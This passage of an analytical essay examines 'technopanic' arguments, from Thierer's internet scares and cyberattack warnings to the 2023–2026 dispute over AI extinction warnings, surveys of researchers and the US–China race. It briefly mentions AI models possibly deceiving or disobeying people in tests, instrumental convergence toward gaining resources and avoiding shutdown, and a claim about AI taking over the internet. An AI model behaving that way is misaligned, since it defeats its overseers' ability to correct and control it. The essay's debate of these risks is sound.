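The alarm proved false or badly exaggerated in all three scares and in nearly every other case in the article. Thierer does not examine warnings that came true, such as those about asbestos and leaded gasoline. His cases therefore show that false alarms happen, but not how common they are. To find that out, someone would have to list warnings as people made them and follow each one to its outcome.

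Thierer could reply that asbestos is not information technology, but some of his judgments about information technology also came too early. He called the 2011 concern about location data on phones greatly overblown, partly because Apple and Google were not sharing the data with others. In 2018, journalists reported that the large American phone carriers had been selling their customers' locations to middlemen.

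The word "panic" raises a similar problem. Thierer's definition mentions only an intense response, which can be justified. But he also says that threat inflation is crucial to all technopanics, so anyone who calls a reaction a technopanic is also claiming that the danger is exaggerated. That claim needs separate evidence, such as the FBI's findings in Illinois. The six reasons for pessimism can't provide it, because parents would worry and newspapers would print bad news whether or not the danger was real.

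The psychologist Orben (2020) also uses the word in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, but she gives a different explanation of why panics recur. She starts with the American pediatrician Mary Preston, who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Later researchers raised nearly the same questions about comic books, television, video games and social media.

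Orben describes a cycle with four stages. The public starts to worry about a new technology. Politicians take up the worry, which wins them attention, and pass the question to scientists. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they reach useful answers, a newer technology arrives and the public starts to worry about that instead.

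Orben finds that research did not calm the public in any of these cases, and that people moved on to the next technology. On this account, the end of a panic is not evidence that the fear was unfounded. Thierer similarly guesses that new fears crowd out old ones, but he doesn't consider that people could lose interest in a real problem in the same way.

Orben shares Thierer's dislike of the precautionary principle, which she calls extreme and likely to hinder useful technology. But she discusses a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much else depends on the technology that controlling it is difficult, expensive and slow. Policymakers who wait for good evidence may therefore act too late, and Orben concludes that policy on new technology may always be something of a gamble.

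Thierer also observes that information is very difficult to control once it has spread, and he takes this as a reason to build resilience instead. His advice makes sense for a technology that is already widespread, but when a technology has not yet spread, the same observation is an argument for acting early, and he doesn't answer that argument.

### The record of cyberattack warnings

More than a decade of events has now tested Thierer's skepticism about cyberattack warnings. He wrote that some attacks had already happened and others probably would, but that talk of cyberwar was generally overblown and that nobody could be "bombed" with binary code. Citing the communication scholar Sean Lawson, he added that modern societies recover from disasters better than planners tend to assume.

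The remark about bombs was doubtful even in 2013. Thierer's article mentions Stuxnet, a cyberattack that had wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility. Later attacks did far more damage. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House blamed the Russian military, called the attack the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, and estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led the operator of the Colonial Pipeline to shut it down for several days. The pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. In 2024 a cyberattack by criminals disabled a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals. One of the hospital trusts later found that a delayed result had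 contributed to a patient's death.

Thierer has been right so far about the comparison with Pearl Harbor. By autumn 2026 no known cyberattack had killed people on anything like that scale. The recoveries also support him. Ukrainian engineers restored the power within hours, partly by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand, and the Colonial Pipeline restarted within a week. Russian hackers did eventually reach an American water utility. In January 2024 a group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn tampered with the controls in Muleshoe, Texas, and made a water tank overflow, and the town switched to manual operation.

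This record shows that people who expected frequent, expensive and disruptive attacks were right, and that Thierer's tone was too relaxed about them. It doesn't prove that the warnings of catastrophe were inflated when people made them. Governments and companies have since spent heavily on security, partly because of those warnings, and nobody knows what would have happened without that spending. Some warnings are too vague to check. Michael McConnell, a former director of national intelligence, said in 2012 that the threat "could literally suck the life's blood out of this country", but he gave no date and no measure of the damage he expected.

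## The charge against people who warn about AI, and the replies

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applied the charge of technopanic to people who say AI could wipe out humanity. Politicians, investors and journalists have since made similar charges in four versions, which they often combine. Some say the warnings are advertising, and some say AI companies want rules that would shut out their rivals. Others say talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already doing. Still others think the people giving the warnings are sincere but wrong.

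### The 2024 paper

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues concede that a technology can pose real threats even when the response to it is a panic. They object to predictions of extinction, which they think crowd out calmer discussion. In their account, the turning point came in February 2023, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In March, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the statement.

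The paper divides the people spreading alarm into two groups. "Panic-as-a-Business" covers nonprofits and their donors, above all the foundation Open Philanthropy, which had spent nearly half a billion dollars on the cause. "AI Panic Marketing" covers companies that promote the power of their products by emphasizing the danger. On the day in July 2023 when the AI company Anthropic launched its chatbot Claude 2, for example, the *Times* ran a profile of the company that dwelt on its employees' fears.

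The paper also lists signs of a technopanic: religious language, references to *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and no mention of those controls' drawbacks. These signs describe how someone writes and what remedy they want. Someone who correctly warned of extinction would probably also sound apocalyptic and demand sweeping controls.

The best evidence for the charge comes from two researchers who interviewed early signers of the pause letter. Most of those signers did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe, and one of them, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, disagreed with almost every line. So the letter made the experts look more afraid of extinction than many of them were.

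The evidence that the coverage frightened the public is mixed. Monmouth University found that the share of Americans who worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence rose from 44 percent in 2015 to 56 percent in 2023. But Monmouth released the second poll a day before Roose's article appeared and weeks before either letter, so neither the article nor the letters can explain the rise. Pew Research Center polls fit the paper's account better. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, although millions of people also tried ChatGPT in those months.

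### From Sacks to Moreno

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay describing himself as both optimistic about technology and deeply afraid. He compared people facing AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but Clark thought that with AI the shapes were real creatures. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Clark said he found the attack perplexing.

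The dispute intensified in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the technology's own developers sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Constantin reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026) that the post passed 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, confirmed that his colleagues believe this and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. A Pentagon official dismissed all of this as a "doom loop".

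Many commentators were hostile. Tenbarge (2026, *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*) described a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic. Ball (*We’re all going to die, but not from AI*) called extinction a story that the industry had imposed. Sharp (2026, *Some of All Fears*) thought anxiety about AI was rational but called the discussion after Coxon's post "absurd and irresponsible".

On October 5, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Moreno asked how it could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He also complained that the warnings don't tell people how AI could defend them against the same threats, according to Stan (2026) in *‘Panic-inducing’: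 Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*.

### Warnings as advertising

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks that warnings about AI help to sell it, "intentional or not". In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, he accepts that the risks can be real and doesn't accuse anyone of lying. But he argues that if people believe AI can end civilization, they will also believe it can handle everyday tasks like email, and that investors who have put in hundreds of billions of dollars need to believe they are buying something extraordinary.

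He has little evidence that anybody buys AI for this reason. He studied more than seventy AI commercials, and the themes he reports are efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. So companies don't seem to think that talk of extinction attracts customers. Investors may respond differently, since they are betting on how powerful the technology will become, but Moreno assumed that the warnings ought to put them off. Either man could be right, and testing their claims would require looking at what customers and investors did after they heard the warnings. American securities law also requires companies that sell shares to disclose serious risks, so an executive who believes in this risk can't easily keep quiet about it.

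The blogger Scott Alexander gave the most thorough reply to the cynics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that experts outside the AI companies are as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

His evidence about company leaders is strong in Amodei's case. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in the technology industry, he took part in a discussion about the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about them. The record of it is 62 pages long. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate. He can't have invented these fears to promote a company he founded in 2021.

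Some of the evidence against the charge comes from people who risked or gave up money. Alexander cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon left Anthropic after about four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and said that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

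Companies have given up less. *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (Hauser, 2026) argues that people who truly believed in the catastrophe would accept some sacrifices to prevent it. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, but *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) found no real sign that Anthropic was slowing down. The reason might be hypocrisy, or it might be the arms race that Amodei described in 2017, in which a company that slows down alone only falls behind.

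Alexander's replies make a deliberate marketing plot very unlikely. They don't weaken Serazio's argument, because a company can profit from a warning that its chief executive believes.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it should restrain, for instance by shutting out smaller competitors. Before Sacks, the investor Marc Andreessen made this charge in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, using an old comparison from economics. During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers made money from it. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from competition.

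This charge is easier to check than the one about advertising, because anyone can look up whom a law covers. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Amodei pointed out in his answer to Sacks. Anthropic was therefore supporting regulation of itself and its largest rivals, while start-ups were mostly exempt. Sacks was right that Anthropic had lobbied for state regulation, but SB 53 is a poor example of regulatory capture.

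Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already making AI more secretive and concentrating it in fewer companies. That could happen even if everyone involved were sincere. Amodei's proposals of September 2026 also deserve some suspicion, because he wanted the leading companies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and such an agreement could protect their lead. Legum finds the proposals rather toothless. If that is right, they would not shut out many competitors either.

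Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants AI regulated, but not by rules that Anthropic and OpenAI design. This seems the sensible conclusion from the risk of regulatory capture, and people can accept it whether they think the danger from AI is large or small.

### Distraction from present harms

The linguist Emily Bender, whom Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote, called the 2023 extinction statement a media stunt that exaggerated the technology and took attention away from "the actual harms being done, now". Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, worries that people who believe the extinction warnings will miss risks such as economic upheaval. Bender and Thierer both criticize the warnings, but Bender wants more attention to present harms so that somebody will stop them, while Thierer mostly wants fewer restrictions.

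This version doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so Alexander's points about sincerity don't answer it. It predicts that concern about extinction should reduce concern about other harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI destroying humanity became more worried about that, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. They were still more concerned about these harms than about extinction.

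Lawmakers don't seem to have lost interest in present harms either. The 2024 paper itself criticizes politicians for threatening far-reaching controls in response to more mundane risks. Italy had banned ChatGPT for a month over privacy, and American senators had proposed bills about privacy and children. Officials and foundations may still spend time and money on extinction risk that would otherwise go to present harms, which the experiments couldn't measure.

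### Sincere but wrong

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued since at least 2018 that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate, and that engineers will build in safeguards as they do with other machines. In October 2026 he and Alexander exchanged open letters. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable, but Pinker's arguments are about whether AI is dangerous and don't depend on anyone being dishonest.

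Some critics rely on history instead. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, such as the famine predictions of the 1960s and 1970s. That series, like Thierer's list of internet scares, leaves out the warnings that came true.

A better historical argument would use earlier warnings from the same people. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei and Clark then worked, announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any piece of text. It withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI released larger and larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Companies also did not pause after the pause letter of 2023. They trained many models more powerful than GPT-4, and no catastrophe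 followed.

Neither warning was badly wrong. OpenAI described the delay as an experiment and hedged its concerns, though many headlines left out these qualifications. Spammers and propagandists later used better models for the purposes OpenAI had feared. The pause letter gave no date by which disaster would strike. But the GPT-2 episode shows that people who warn about AI can judge a system too dangerous to release when it isn't. Alexander describes the Amodei of those years as "anxious to the point of paranoia" about releasing OpenAI's work. He offers this as evidence of sincerity, and it is. But someone who has expected a danger since 2013 may also see it too readily. Robert Jervis found the same weakness in honest analysts who expected Iraq to have weapons.

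Critics also often think the industry exaggerates what AI can do. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at *MIT Technology Review*, who observed in 2023 that technology companies tend to oversell their products. But AI has become far more capable since then, so it is harder to dismiss the warnings by arguing that the technology will never be powerful enough.

A capable model is not necessarily dangerous, though. It could solve research problems in mathematics without having goals of its own or resisting anyone. But the faster models improve, the less time there is to find out whether people can control them.

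The wording of a warning also matters. Legum quotes Amodei as saying that within six to twelve months AI models "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". That is a worst-case estimate, like the missile figures of 1957, and readers who take it as a forecast will be more frightened than it justifies. Hubinger's 10 percent is a probability estimate, but it isn't based on any agreed method.

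### The search for a disinterested analysis

Alexander's main evidence for his claim about independent experts is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. He reports that over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and that 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

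AI Impacts also ran the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 round, between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents put the chance above 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. Alexander's "at least" also counts people who answered exactly 10 percent, a natural choice when you are unsure. "About half" is therefore a safer summary than "over half", but either share is far too large for the concern to be a corporate invention.

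The survey is much weaker as evidence of how large the danger is. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that the questions invited baseless speculation because they did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is worth knowing whether most researchers are concerned. Both have a point. The survey records opinions, and a respondent who writes "10 percent" probably did not calculate that figure.

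Many respondents to such surveys may not know the arguments well either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports on a survey of 111 AI experts. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them.

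Independence from the companies is also a matter of degree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 50 percent, and he left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Bengio is similarly alarmed. LeCun isn't worried, but he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Nonprofits have stakes as well. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute behind the pause letter, had led an early investment in Anthropic, though a pause would hardly have helped Anthropic. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, an academic skeptic, observes that donors deliberately built up the field that studies extinction risk.

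Anonymity removes some of the reasons experts might exaggerate. In a 2026 study of catastrophic AI risks, researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT removed the experts' names from their answers and reported only totals. Experts therefore couldn't use their answers to impress an employer or a donor, though their colleagues' beliefs could still influence them.

The debate over AI has no evidence like the satellite photographs that ended the missile gap. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the companies' models would come closest. Evaluators could find out what the models can do and whether they deceive or disobey people in tests. They would still have to judge what the results imply for later, more powerful models, and independent experts who see the same results may well continue to disagree about this.

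### The race with China

People who oppose AI regulation make frightening claims too. Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the single greatest risk in the same essay where he made fun of people for "freaking out" about AI. Sacks has often warned that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. Supporters of regulation reply that this is threat inflation, and the comparison with the missile gap is tempting because the United States was ahead in that race too.

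Alexander sets out the evidence in an essay that Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarizes and disputes. He estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and that the safety rules under discussion would add at most 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model. Export controls on chips matter far more, since the American advantage could range from 1.7-fold to thirtyfold depending on how strict they are. Yet some people who oppose safety rules because of China also support selling it chips. Sacks, for example, defended sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025.

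Sacks defended this apparent inconsistency by arguing that Chinese companies that can buy American chips will depend on them, and that Huawei will have fewer customers. Even if he were inconsistent, China could still be catching up. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, despite having less computing power than OpenAI, released a model that roughly matched one OpenAI had introduced only months earlier.

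Strange Loop Canon objects that safety work can't be separated from the rest of a company's work. Evaluators and approvals slow down everyone around them, so the true cost is higher than the cost of testing. Alexander replied that he had already allowed for this. Testing alone might add a thousandth to the cost, and people at AI companies had suggested multiplying that by ten to cover complexity, staff and delay. An estimate based on a few conversations is rough, but it would have to be many times too low for rules of this kind to erase a tenfold lead.

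His calculation does not cover the slowdown that Amodei and others began to call for in 2026. If American companies held back for a year and Chinese companies didn't, a lead of some months could disappear. The warning about China is inflated when people use it against testing and reporting requirements, but it is a serious objection to a slowdown by the United States alone.
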